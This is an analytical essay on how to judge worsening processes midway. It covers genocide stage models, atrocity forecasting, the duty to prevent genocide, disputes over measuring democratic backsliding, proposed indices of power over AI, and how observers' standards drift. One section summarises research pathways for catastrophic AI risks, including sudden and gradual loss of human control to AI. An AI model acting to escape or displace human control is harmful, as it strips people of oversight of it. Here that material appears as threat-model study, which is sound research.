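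This allows an evaluator to infer earlier stages from a later one, but not to predict later stages. For example, an evaluator who finds ghettos can infer that the authorities have already divided the population into groups. That division alone would have given little reason to expect ghettos, because Stanton accepts that classification and symbolisation are universal. By his account, every country is therefore at least at stage 2.

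The stage numbers in Stanton's model of genocide do not measure how far a process has gone. He gives no typical length for a stage and no probability that the next will follow. The same law can fall under different stages in different versions of the model. In 1998 he listed laws against intermarriage under Polarisation, stage 5 of 8, but an observer using the 2012 version could count such a law as Discrimination, stage 3 of 10. A country may also show signs of several stages at once, so an evaluator who reports only the highest one leaves out the evidence of the others. Even the last stage, denial, does not mean that the process is over, since Stanton considers it among the surest signs that more massacres will follow.

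The stages are more useful for choosing a response. In the 1998 version, Stanton recommends shutting down hate radio during Dehumanisation, denying visas to militia leaders during Organisation and protecting moderate politicians during Polarisation. For Preparation, he recommends a "Genocide Alert" and, if the political will exists, plans for armed intervention. Pine points out in *Genocide* that only the state can carry out many of the early measures, such as banning militias, and it may not want to. Some measures can also remove a sign without stopping the process. Burundi banned the words "Hutu" and "Tutsi" until the 1980s, but people replaced them with code words, so an observer who tracked the two names would have learned very little.

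### Countries that did not go on to genocide

The cases Stanton is said to have started from all ended in genocide. Like the 40 completed processes in the ten-stage chain, they leave out processes that stopped partway, and adding more genocides would not solve this. A proper test would take a sample of countries that had reached, say, Dehumanisation and count how many went on to Extermination. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Stanton's stages.

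The political scientist Barbara Harff came closer with a different set of risk factors. According to Deborah Mayersen's *On the Path to Genocide*, Harff examined 126 cases of internal war and regime collapse between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or to politicide, the mass killing of political opponents. Almost three in four of these severe crises led to neither. Harff then compared the two groups, and in later work she found seven factors that raised the risk, including earlier genocides, autocratic government, an exclusionary ideology among the ruling elite and low openness to trade. Mayersen cautions that such studies use broad definitions to collect enough cases, so they may identify the conditions for smaller massacres as much as those for genocide.

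Apartheid South Africa shows how misleading a high stage number can be. Its government classified people by race, denied most of them the vote and forcibly moved millions from their homes. Stanton's 2012 version lists forced displacement under Persecution, so on a plain reading South Africa reached stage 8 of 10, but it never reached stage 9. The sociologist Leo Kuper, whose work Mayersen summarises, attributed this partly to the economy's dependence on nonwhite labour. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this kind of restraint. Stanton never called the stages inexorable, so an evaluator also has to examine whatever is holding the process back, which the stage number does not measure.

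### Rwanda's 32 years of warning

In January 1962, United Nations commissioner Majid Rahnema reported on a visit to Rwanda, which was about to become independent. He saw "the symptoms of an explosive situation". He thought the tension might lead to the gradual extermination of most of the Tutsi minority, or to violence and possibly civil war. The genocide came 32 years later, in 1994, and by Mayersen's figure killed close to a million people.

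For much of the time in between, Rahnema seemed wrong. By the mid-1970s, experts on Rwanda were predicting ethnic unity. In the 1980s, politicians argued more about regions than about ethnicity, and as late as 1991 some Rwandans scoffed at the idea of ethnic politics. Mayersen asks whether the 1962 warning was a sign of what was coming or an accident of history.

The answer depends partly on which of Rahnema's forecasts one grades. Tutsi refugees invaded from abroad in 1963, and massacres of Tutsi followed that year and the next. Mayersen does not count these as genocide, but Rahnema's forecast of violence had come true within two years. The quiet years that followed were not enough on their own for an expert in 1975 to conclude that the danger had passed. If the risk of genocide had stayed at 2% a year from 1962 onwards, there would still have been a 77% chance of reaching 1975 without one,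 and a 48% chance of one occurring at some point in the 32 years to 1994.

The risk probably did not stay constant, however, and Mayersen proposes a model in which it rises and falls. The model begins with a minority that faces legal discrimination, serious internal strife, and a dominant group that believes the minority threatens its power. The dominant group often responds with massacres, though its response depends on local circumstances. Tension usually recedes afterwards, but repeated cycles make later escalation easier, until a genocidal ideology may emerge, followed by a propaganda campaign. When the killing starts depends on the circumstances of the particular case. Mayersen claims only a limited ability to predict, and only in the later stages.

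On this model, two equally calm countries can differ in risk if one has been through a massacre and the other has not. Harff's finding about earlier genocides supports this. But Mayersen built the model from only two histories, the Rwandan and the Armenian. She chose them partly because each included earlier massacres that had stopped, which let her compare a country with itself at different times. In the Armenian case, these included the massacres of 1894–96, in which more than 100,000 Ottoman Armenians died. Because both countries eventually suffered genocide, we cannot tell from them how often massacres stop and a country then remains at peace.

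Harff compared hostile and cooperative events in Rwanda in the year before the genocide began in April 1994 with those in Burundi in 1993 and Zaire in 1990–92, two high-risk situations that she classed as not having escalated to genocide. In Zaire, cooperation between the parties rarely stopped, even when conflict was intense. In Rwanda, it peaked six months before the genocide and almost entirely stopped two months later. Someone judging Rwanda in October 1993 would therefore have seen the most cooperation of the year, but by December there was a sharp warning, about four months before the genocide. Three cases are too few to show how often cooperation collapses like this without a genocide following.

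### When the slow process does the killing

Stage models put mass killing near the end of a long process. But in genocide by attrition, perpetrators destroy a group slowly by depriving its members of what they need to live. The sociologist Helen Fein coined the term in 1997 in a study of the Warsaw Ghetto, Cambodia and Sudan. Rosenberg (2016), in *El genocidio es un proceso, no un acontecimiento* ("Genocide is a process, not an event"), defines it as policies and practices that do not kill people immediately but lead to their slow, steady death and the group's destruction.

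Fein attributes about 13.7% of the Jewish deaths in the Holocaust, or more than 800,000 of six million, to disease and starvation in the ghettos before deportation to the camps. Stanton's 1998 text puts ghettos under Preparation, along with confining people to a famine-struck region and starving them. An evaluator who followed it literally would record these deaths as a step towards the harm, when they are already harm, whether or not the perpetrators go on to open killing.

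Attrition can also make a worsening situation look better. Eric Reeves, who followed the conflict in Darfur, wrote in 2005 that planned disease and malnutrition had overtaken violence as the main means of destruction there. He placed the change in 2004 but said nobody would ever know exactly when it happened. An observer who counted only violent deaths might have concluded that the crisis was easing.

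The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers this method. Its definition of genocide includes deliberately inflicting on a group "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". Intent is hard to prove, because people also starve in wars and droughts that nobody planned to use against them. Death rates alone cannot establish intent, so an evaluator would need evidence about decisions, such as orders to turn back food convoys bound for one group's villages.

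Rosenberg doubts that there is a single genocidal process. She thinks Stanton's stages are general enough to fit most genocides, but that the order of events and the methods vary too much for one linear model. She prefers a list of features that are likely to appear at various points. Such a list would help an evaluator notice attrition early, but it would not measure how far the process has gone.

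### Forecasting mass killing instead of genocide

Researchers at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project estimate how likely a new mass killing is to begin in each country over the next two years. They do not try to place countries on a path. The project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) defines a mass killing as deliberate action by armed groups that kills at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians within a year, in the country where the groups operate, and that targets the victims as part of a group.

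The researchers forecast mass killing rather than genocide because there have been too few genocides to train a statistical model. Even under Harff's broad definition, only about three dozen occurred between 1955 and 1997. The researchers also want to avoid disputes over the word "genocide", which can distract governments from preventing the killing.

The 2025–26 forecasts used 30 variables. Some resemble Stanton's stages, such as the share of the population that faces discrimination. Others measure coup attempts, battle deaths, censorship, past mass killings and population size. The forecasts also used infant mortality, which is not a stage of genocide. The two approaches differ here because a variable can improve a forecast without driving the process. Reducing infant mortality, for example, wouldn't necessarily make a massacre less likely.

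In the latest ranking of 168 countries, from December 2025, Myanmar comes first, followed by Chad, Sudan and India. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that the researchers put India's chance of a new mass killing before the end of 2026 at 7.5%, and ranked it highest among countries without large-scale violence already under way. The researchers therefore think India is far more likely than not to avoid a new mass killing, even though it ranks fourth.

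### How well the rankings have done

The Early Warning Project counts the top 30 countries in its model's ranking as high risk. Its *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports that 64% of the mass killings that have begun since 1994 were in countries that the model placed in its top 30 during the two years before. Thirty countries picked at random from 168 would include about 18% of new mass killings. The model also gave an average risk of 8% in years when a mass killing began and 3% in other years. So it separates dangerous situations from safer ones fairly well, but more than a third of new mass killings began outside the high-risk group. Most countries on any list will also have no new mass killing. If three began in two years, the list would typically include two of the affected countries, and the other 28 would look like false alarms.

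These figures call for some caution. The project launched only in 2015, so for most of the period since 1994 the researchers must have applied the model to past years instead of publishing forecasts in advance. The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) reports some early results, in which Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan all ranked among the highest-risk countries before state-led mass killings began there. The researchers thought the record was too short to assess with much confidence.

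The project judges the timing of its forecasts strictly. A forecast that comes a year too early counts against the model, so Rahnema's warning of genocide would have failed badly. Since 2018 the researchers have used a two-year window instead of a one-year window. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* explains that the exact timing of an outbreak is hard to forecast and that governments need time to prepare a response.

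The rankings also measure something narrower than an intermediate evaluation does. Myanmar's position reflects the chance of a new mass killing, separate from any already under way. It does not show how many people have died so far or whether anyone could still stop the present killing.

Håvard Hegre, a political scientist who contributed to *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* by Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022), objects to fixed thresholds. For 2020, a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year would include the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region but leave out Mali and Burkina Faso, which he doubts are fundamentally different. Forecasts of 900 and 200 deaths would count as the same because both fall below the threshold. Slow killing could also be missed, since a policy that starved 900 people to death every year for a decade would never reach the threshold. Hegre would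 prefer to forecast the number of deaths month by month, including those in conflicts already under way.

His own forecasting system, VIEWS, now projects death tolls. ReliefWeb (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These results are not directly comparable with the Early Warning Project's 64%, because political violence tends to continue for years once it has begun, which makes the deadliest countries easier to predict than the places where a mass killing will start.

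In the same volume, Clionadh Raleigh, who founded a project that records conflicts around the world, makes a broader objection. She argues that violence takes such different forms in different countries that building a global model means looking for a consistency that does not exist. She also points out that people already know where today's conflicts are and often don't respond. She recommends detailed studies of particular places. The Early Warning Project partly agrees. Its *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* presents the ranking as a starting point for further analysis. A ranking can help a government choose which 30 countries to study, but it can't replace the studies.

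### A legal duty that begins with a serious risk

International law does not require a state to identify a stage before acting. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro (2007), the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide, though it had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it.

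According to the Court, this duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all the means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its capacity to influence the likely perpetrators, and Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs. A state does not break the duty merely because its efforts fail, but it cannot excuse doing nothing by arguing that it would have failed anyway.

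The Court did not define "serious risk" as a percentage, so it is unclear how the standard would apply to a statistical forecast. The Court relied on much more specific evidence, including what the authorities in Belgrade knew about the hatred between the communities around Srebrenica. A country's place in a top 30 would probably not be enough by itself, but other governments might find it harder to justify not investigating further.

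The Court added that a state can be held responsible for breaking this duty only if genocide takes place. Suppose two governments each know of a serious risk of genocide in a neighbouring country and do nothing. If genocide follows in only one of those countries, only one government can be held responsible, although both ignored the same danger. The duty therefore starts with a judgement of risk, while liability also depends on what happens later, which a government cannot know when it decides what to do.

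### Stepwise pathways for AI risks

Researchers have also begun to describe AI catastrophes in steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covers six risks: attacks with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin identifies a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it and a consequence, then draws one example scenario as a flowchart and considers where people could interrupt it. In the biological case, a developer releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, someone uses it to help make one, and the agent's release harms people. Developers could limit the tool's capabilities at the start, and governments could reduce the severity of a pandemic near the end.

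The pathway for gradual loss of control follows the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' account. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Chin thinks little can be done at the start of this pathway, because people want capable AI for good reasons. Most of the effort would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of those who lose work.

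The scheme of hazard, event and consequence suits an attack better than a slow decline. Chin acknowledges that no single event triggers environmental damage. The same is true of labour displacement, which could take decades, and an evaluator who waited for "the event" would have to decide how many lost jobs were enough to count as one. The pathway therefore gives an order in which to look for changes, but it does not show how far along a society is.

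Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as the historical precedent for gradual loss of control. A single large sell order, followed by selling from high-speed trading algorithms, helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values before prices recovered, all in less than half an hour. Automated trading had taken years to spread through the market, so the crash shows how gradual adoption can make a sudden failure possible. But this pattern is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulation and trigger than to the slow loss of jobs in the flowchart. Because prices recovered so quickly, the crash provides no evidence about irreversible losses.

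Atrocity forecasters can compare countries where mass killings began with the many more where they did not. Nobody can do this for a permanent loss of human control to AI, because it has never happened. Chin acknowledges that he gives only one scenario for each risk and assigns no probabilities. Even careful probability estimates would have to rely heavily on judgement, because there are no completed cases to check them against.

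Researchers could still test some of the links separately, for instance by studying what happened to workers in industries that automated quickly. Such studies would need to include cases where the expected harm did not follow, as Harff's did. They would help an evaluator judge the early parts of the pathway, although past automation may be a poor guide if AI can replace people in almost every kind of work at once. There are no past cases of the final link, from widespread unemployment to a permanent loss of human control.

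## How can harms of several kinds be combined in one assessment?

An evaluator can measure what people have lost so far without knowing how the process will end, but the losses are of different kinds. Workers may receive a smaller share of national income while voters lose leverage over the government and caseworkers forget how to decide a claim by hand. To reach an overall judgement, the evaluator has to choose which losses to include, how to put them on a scale, whether a gain in one area can make up for a loss in another, and what to do when one loss makes another worse. Political scientists face the same choices when they measure the decline of democracies, and they disagree about the results.

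### Choosing the dimensions and their scales

Each kind of loss measured separately is a dimension, and the choice of dimensions can determine the verdict before anyone collects data. Suppose a president leaves elections alone but takes over the courts. An evaluator who defines democracy as competitive elections will find no decline, while one who also counts independent courts and a free press will find a good deal. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues therefore argue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that researchers should define democracy before they choose what to measure.

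Dimensions can also overlap. If an evaluator counts closed newspapers, dismissed journalists and falling newspaper sales as three dimensions, and the independence of the courts as one, the press gets three times the weight of the courts, perhaps unintentionally.

Rating scales cause further problems when their steps are unequal or their categories are too broad. The Database of Political Institutions, a widely used dataset, rates legislatures from 1 to 7 for how competitive their elections are. A country with no legislature gets 1 and a country with an unelected one gets 2. If several parties win seats, the country gets 6 when the largest party holds more than 75% of them and 7 when it holds less. An evaluator who treats these steps as equal counts appointing an assembly as the same amount of progress as bringing the largest party's share of seats below 75%. The top category is also so broad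 that a ruling party could raise its share from 45% to 74% and the country would still get 7. That is a serious fault in a measure of gradual harm, because much of the process could take place within that category.

### Comparing stages without weights

Some comparisons don't require weights. One stage is worse than another by dominance if it is worse on at least one dimension and better on none. Losses of 25%, 20% and 30% are worse by dominance than losses of 20% on all three dimensions, however the dimensions are weighted. The evaluator only has to know which loss is larger on each dimension, so the dimensions don't need a common unit.

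Dominance leaves many pairs of stages unranked. If two stages were equally likely to be the worse one on each dimension, and the dimensions were independent, one stage would dominate the other in 25% of cases with three dimensions. With ten dimensions, it would do so in only 0.2% of cases. Dominance is more common in practice because losses often occur together, but a small recovery on one dimension is enough to rule it out. Dominance also does not show how much worse one stage is than another.

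### Three ways to combine the same losses

Norland and Westland are imaginary countries that have each automated much of their economies. Since a fixed baseline year, people in Norland have lost 20% of their income from work, 20% of their influence over the government and 20% of their independent news reporting. In Westland, the losses are 5%, 5% and 50%. Suppose all three can be measured fairly, though this would be hard for political influence. Norland has lost more income and influence, but Westland has lost more news reporting, so neither is worse by dominance, and an overall verdict depends on the rule for combining the losses.

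| Rule | Norland (20, 20, 20) | Westland (5, 5, 50) | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 20% | 20% | neither |
| Product of what remains | 0.51 | 0.45 | Westland |
| Worst single loss | 20% | 50% | Westland |

An evaluator who takes the mean assumes that a point matters equally on every dimension, and that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. This suits losses of the same kind, such as money a household loses from three sources. An evaluator who uses unequal weights changes how large a gain is needed to offset a loss, but still assumes that a gain can offset it. If news reporting has weight *w* and the other two dimensions share the rest, Westland's weighted loss is 5 + 45*w*, while Norland's is 20 whatever the weights. Westland is worse off when *w* exceeds one third. Two evaluators who differ only slightly about the importance of the press can reach opposite verdicts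 from the same data.

Multiplying the fractions that remain gives Norland a score of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 and Westland a score of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5. Multiplication suits things that people need together. A fair election requires citizens who may vote, opponents who may stand and an honest count, and if one of these disappears, the other two are of little use. Knutsen and colleagues note that the political scientists Munck and Verkuilen recommend multiplication for attributes that are necessary in this way. But the method requires scales with a true zero. On the seven-point scale for legislatures, a country with no legislature scores 1, and multiplying by 1 would leave the product of its other scores unchanged.

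The worst single loss is the right measure when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, as with a dike, which protects a town only as well as its lowest section does. It also suits people who think some losses are unacceptable whatever anyone gains elsewhere. But it ignores the other dimensions. If Westland's two smaller losses also rose to 50%, its score would stay the same. The result also depends on a single measurement, which may be wrong.

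The rules differ most when something improves. Suppose that incomes in Westland rise to 40% above the baseline. The mean loss drops from 20% to 5%, and the product rises to about 0.67, which is better than Norland's. The worst loss stays at 50%, because half of the country's independent reporting is still gone. Under a plain mean, a generous enough version of the citizens' income that Kulveit and colleagues discuss could offset almost any loss of political influence. An evaluator who wants to prevent this can count any gain as a loss of zero, which would keep Westland's mean at about 18%.

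Researchers can also combine additive and multiplicative rules. The Varieties of Democracy project scores 179 countries each year. Its Electoral Democracy Index is the average of an additive and a multiplicative index of the same five components: suffrage, elected officials, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. Suppose that a country scored 1 on four components and 0 on suffrage. With equal weights, the additive index would be 0.8 and the multiplicative index 0, so the country would score 0.4. It would lose far more than a fifth of the maximum score for its lack of suffrage, but its score would not fall to zero.

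### Losses that make other losses worse

If half of a country's independent reporting disappears, a court ruling against the government matters less, because fewer people will hear of it. Multiplying the scores for each dimension allows for interactions like this, but it fixes their strength in advance, since halving any one score always halves the total. An evaluator who has evidence about how two particular losses interact should use that evidence instead.

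A loss can also make later losses more likely. For example, a government that has silenced the press can replace judges more easily. The added risk to the courts is prospective harm and should not lower their current score. An evaluator who lowers the score now because the government may replace the judges, and lowers it again when the government does so, counts the same harm twice.

### One index or several indicators

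A single index is easy to follow and to publicise. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, give the example of the Human Development Index, which widened a debate about national income to include health and education. They also repeat a warning, from a handbook by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that a badly made index can invite simplistic conclusions and hide failures.

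Ratings of democracy in the United States show how much a single figure can leave out. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) compares three indices, and V-Dem's electoral index is a fourth.

| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Fall, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18 |
| V-Dem Electoral Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 10 |
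| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 3 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2 |

All four measures fell, but one fell nine times as far as another. According to V-Dem, the largest drops were in the indicators for oversight of the president, the rule of law, media censorship and academic freedom, while those for suffrage and the conduct of elections changed little or not at all. That stability is partly an artefact, because V-Dem's experts score elections only in years when one takes place. The 2025 election figures are therefore still based on the 2024 elections, which limited how far the electoral index could fall.

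An evaluator can publish an index with its components and recalculate it with different weights to see whether the verdict changes. This check is useful, but it can't reveal a dimension that the evaluator left out. Records of individual events, such as the dismissal of a judge, give more detail about how democratic erosion happens. Democratic Erosion (2025), in a guide to measuring erosion, cautions that such records are hard to combine into figures that can be compared between countries.

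### The dispute over democratic backsliding

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy, usually by the people in power and often in small steps. V-Dem and Freedom House, which both rely on expert judgement, recorded a global decline in democracy during the 2010s. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked for the same decline in facts that need little judgement, such as who won an election, and found few signs of it.

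Ruling parties had lost power at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of votes and seats had, if anything, gone down. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They tried to evade the limit in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists had been in prison since about 2000, but fewer had been murdered since about 2008. Little and Meng also averaged 12 equally weighted indicators into a summary index. In 2020 the index was close to its highest level since 1980, while the expert ratings had declined modestly.

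Little and Meng offer two explanations, which could both be true. Experts who read more and more news about threats to democracy may have begun to judge the same conduct more harshly. Or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the factual indicators miss. Little and Meng doubt that subtlety explains everything, because leaders who had become better at undermining democracy should be winning more elections, and they are not. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes leaders would otherwise have been about as popular as before. If they governed worse and also made elections more unfair in their own favour, the two effects could cancel out. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility and know of no evidence about it.

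Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied with several tests for shared pessimism among experts. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined significantly, 11 improved, and more than 100 did neither, whereas shared pessimism should have made most countries decline together. Experts can also revise their old scores, and those who had become stricter might be expected to lower them. Fewer than 1.4% changed any scores in the versions of the data from 2019 onwards, and those who did were not consistently more negative.

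These results are evidence against a crude bias, though an expert who has become stricter might not go back to old scores. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that experts who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts, but a mood shared by all experts would not produce a difference between the two groups. Little and Meng point out in their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that none of the tests directly addresses a change in standards common to all experts. Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's statistical model probably could not correct for such a change.

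The factual indicators also have faults. Knutsen and colleagues used Little and Meng's index to calculate scores for individual countries. China had a perfect score from 1982 to 2017 because the index had data on only four indicators for it, all easy to satisfy. Its score fell to 0.75 in 2018, when it abolished presidential term limits. Turkey scored highest in 1980, the year the army seized power.

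Little and Meng reply that they built the index to track world averages, not to rate countries. This partly answers the criticism, because an error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect a trend, but it doesn't address the missing data. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of the yearly country records lacked at least a quarter of the indicators, and that democracy, as measured by V-Dem, was more likely to be declining where indicators were missing. The averages may therefore miss some of the decline.

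In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, two of whom also signed the V-Dem reply, tried to combine the two kinds of evidence by using observable facts to predict the expert ratings. The decline they report begins later and is milder than in some of the original ratings. They conclude that the average level of democracy either stayed the same or fell modestly.

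Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of period and weights. Knutsen and colleagues found it hard to see any global trend in changes over one year, but over ten years far more countries had declined than improved. A regulator who compares a shrinking wetland only with last year's survey would also find the trend hard to see. As for weights, V-Dem reports that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, but according to the summary of its 2026 report, reproduced by beSpacific, democracy for the average global citizen is back at its 1978 level. Both can be true because the second measure weights countries by population, which makes a decline in India count far more than one in Slovenia. When Little and Meng weighted their own index by population, it also fell from about 2018, but the result depended heavily on India and China.

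Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in particular countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, and they say none of their critics disputes that electoral competition held steady worldwide. The two sides still disagree about how to judge erosion that has not yet changed who wins elections. Election results are easy to check, but they arrive years apart and may be among the last things to change. An index of election results and constitutional rules would probably have shown almost no change in the United States in 2025. Expert ratings can register such erosion within the year, but outsiders cannot easily tell why the experts changed their ratings. Little and Meng suggest asking experts for more factual information, such as the share of the media that the state owns. This would make some early signs easier to check, though the figures would not include outlets whose private owners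 are merely friendly with the president.

### Measuring power over AI

Kim and colleagues propose to do for AI what V-Dem does for democracy. Their AI Power Disparity Index would track how much power four groups have over one another: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, which includes the general public. They define power as a relation between human actors in which the wishes of one affect what another does, and they divide it into six parts:

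- **Bases:** the resources an actor can draw on, such as data or money.
- **Means:** the ways of using them, such as passing a law.
- **Scope:** the behaviour of the other actor that can change.
- **Degree:** how much more or less likely that behaviour becomes.
- **Cost to the actor that exerts power.**
- **Cost to the other actor of complying.**

Four groups have 12 one-way relations between them, and with six entries for each, that makes 72 entries. Dividing the technology sector into separate companies would add more. Kim and colleagues warn that the entries may have no common unit, since one actor may have more money while another has stronger legal means. They would therefore publish the separate assessments alongside an overall profile for each group.

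They leave the indicators to a panel that would use the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, repeating this until the answers settle. Anonymity is particularly useful because a campaigner might otherwise defer to an engineer from a large company. The aim is not to make power equal, since governments should have more power than companies to make regulations.

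Kim and colleagues have published a framework without any measured values. Their preliminary view is that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and more capable models. But these are all bases of power, and Kim and colleagues list treating power as just resources as a common mistake in measuring it. To show that companies have gained power, they would need evidence that governments, universities or the public now act differently because of what companies want.

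The index would also miss much of gradual disempowerment, because it covers only power that people have over other people. If executives handed more and more decisions to AI systems they did not understand, the index could show that their company was as powerful as ever even though nobody in it was in charge.

### Why adoption figures are not enough

AI use is much easier to measure than disempowerment, and several existing indices cover investment, research, readiness or use at work. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such figures do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who let AI write all of their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be building exactly what they want in a tenth of the time.

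The post suggests looking for other signs. Researchers could interview people who use AI and ask whether they feel less in control. They could test how well people predict what a system will do, since being able to control a system gives people little power if they don't know what their choices will do. They could also send human supervisors decisions that contain deliberate errors and count how many they approve.

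Suppose two benefit offices each let an AI system draft 90% of their decisions, and researchers plant 20 wrongful refusals among the drafts in each office. Caseworkers in the first office catch 18 of them, and those in the second catch 3. Both offices have the same adoption figures, but only in the first are people still really deciding claims.

A reader's reply to the post adds that such tests tend to reveal the failures testers expect and miss those caused by an institution's incentives. For example, a caseworker may notice a wrongful refusal but let it stand because her managers will blame her if she overrules the system and turns out to be wrong.

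## How can real worsening be told from changed standards, more reporting or wider use?

Recorded harms from an automated system might triple in a year because the system has become more dangerous, because reviewers of complaints now count more things as harm, because victims have become more willing to complain, or because three times as many people use the system. An evaluator who cannot separate these explanations does not know whether the harmful process has advanced. The count can also stay flat while the harm worsens, if people have stopped noticing it.

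### Observers who get used to things

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported that people let misconduct pass more often when it grows slowly. In their first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of each jar's value. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid more, but there was a 10% chance of a check that would cost them $5 if the estimate was too far out. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the slow-rise group approved 52% of them and the other group approved 24%.

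In a second experiment with 74 people, Gino and Bazerman asked participants for their own estimates after they had seen the inflated ones. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group. The first group's idea of what a $10 jar looked like seemed to have shifted a little.

These numbers are now weak evidence. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a failed direct replication of one of the studies. He no longer stands by the paper's claims and reports that he never had the raw data. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint papers. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt and no successful one. The idea may still be right, but it needs other evidence. The Association for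 Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes a separate experiment in which people cheated at double the rate when the opportunities to cheat grew gradually. However, that experiment tested wrongdoers, and an evaluator needs evidence about the people watching them.

Research on weather gives better evidence that observers grow used to change. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) compared more than two billion social media posts from the United States with local temperatures. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the time of year, but this effect was weaker if the same unusual temperatures had occurred in recent years. Their sense of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier. A county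 that warmed steadily could therefore become much hotter over several decades without ever seeming very strange to its residents.

Moore and colleagues also used the posts to check whether people had adapted to extreme temperatures. They measured how positive or negative the posts' language was, and found that these temperatures lowered people's mood as much as before, even after people had stopped remarking on them. Posts on one social network are an indirect measure of what a population notices, but the finding is a good reason not to treat a fall in complaints as a fall in harm.

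### Standards can also become stricter

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers showed some of the students fewer and fewer blue dots. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. The other students, who saw as many blue dots as before, did not change their answers.

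The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would definitely become less common, when they told participants to be consistent, and when they paid them for consistency. It also appeared with more complicated judgements. As threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. Other participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected ambiguous ones that they would have let through earlier. Levari and colleagues suggest that this effect may keep people who work to reduce a social problem from noticing their own success.

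In a gradually worsening process, by contrast, bad cases become more common. When Levari and colleagues increased the number of blue dots, participants became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. If people judge harms in the same way, minor abuses will stop looking like abuses as serious ones multiply. But they tested an increase only with dots. Their experiments with faces and research proposals made the bad cases rarer, so those experiments do not show that moral standards slacken when misconduct spreads.

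One explanation is that people judge each case by its rank among the cases they have seen recently. If most of the recent dots were purple, a borderline dot is among the bluest, and people call it blue. Albrecht and Spektor review this account in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* and point out that it can't explain, for example, why the effect appears in judgements of women's body size but not of men's, which suggests that cultural expectations also matter.

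In other settings, rarity has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe a large body of research in which people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, miss a higher proportion of examples and become more reluctant to identify an ambiguous item as what they are looking for. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), the direction of the effect can depend on whether people are told after each judgement if they were right. Experience may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, and experts when fractures were common, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

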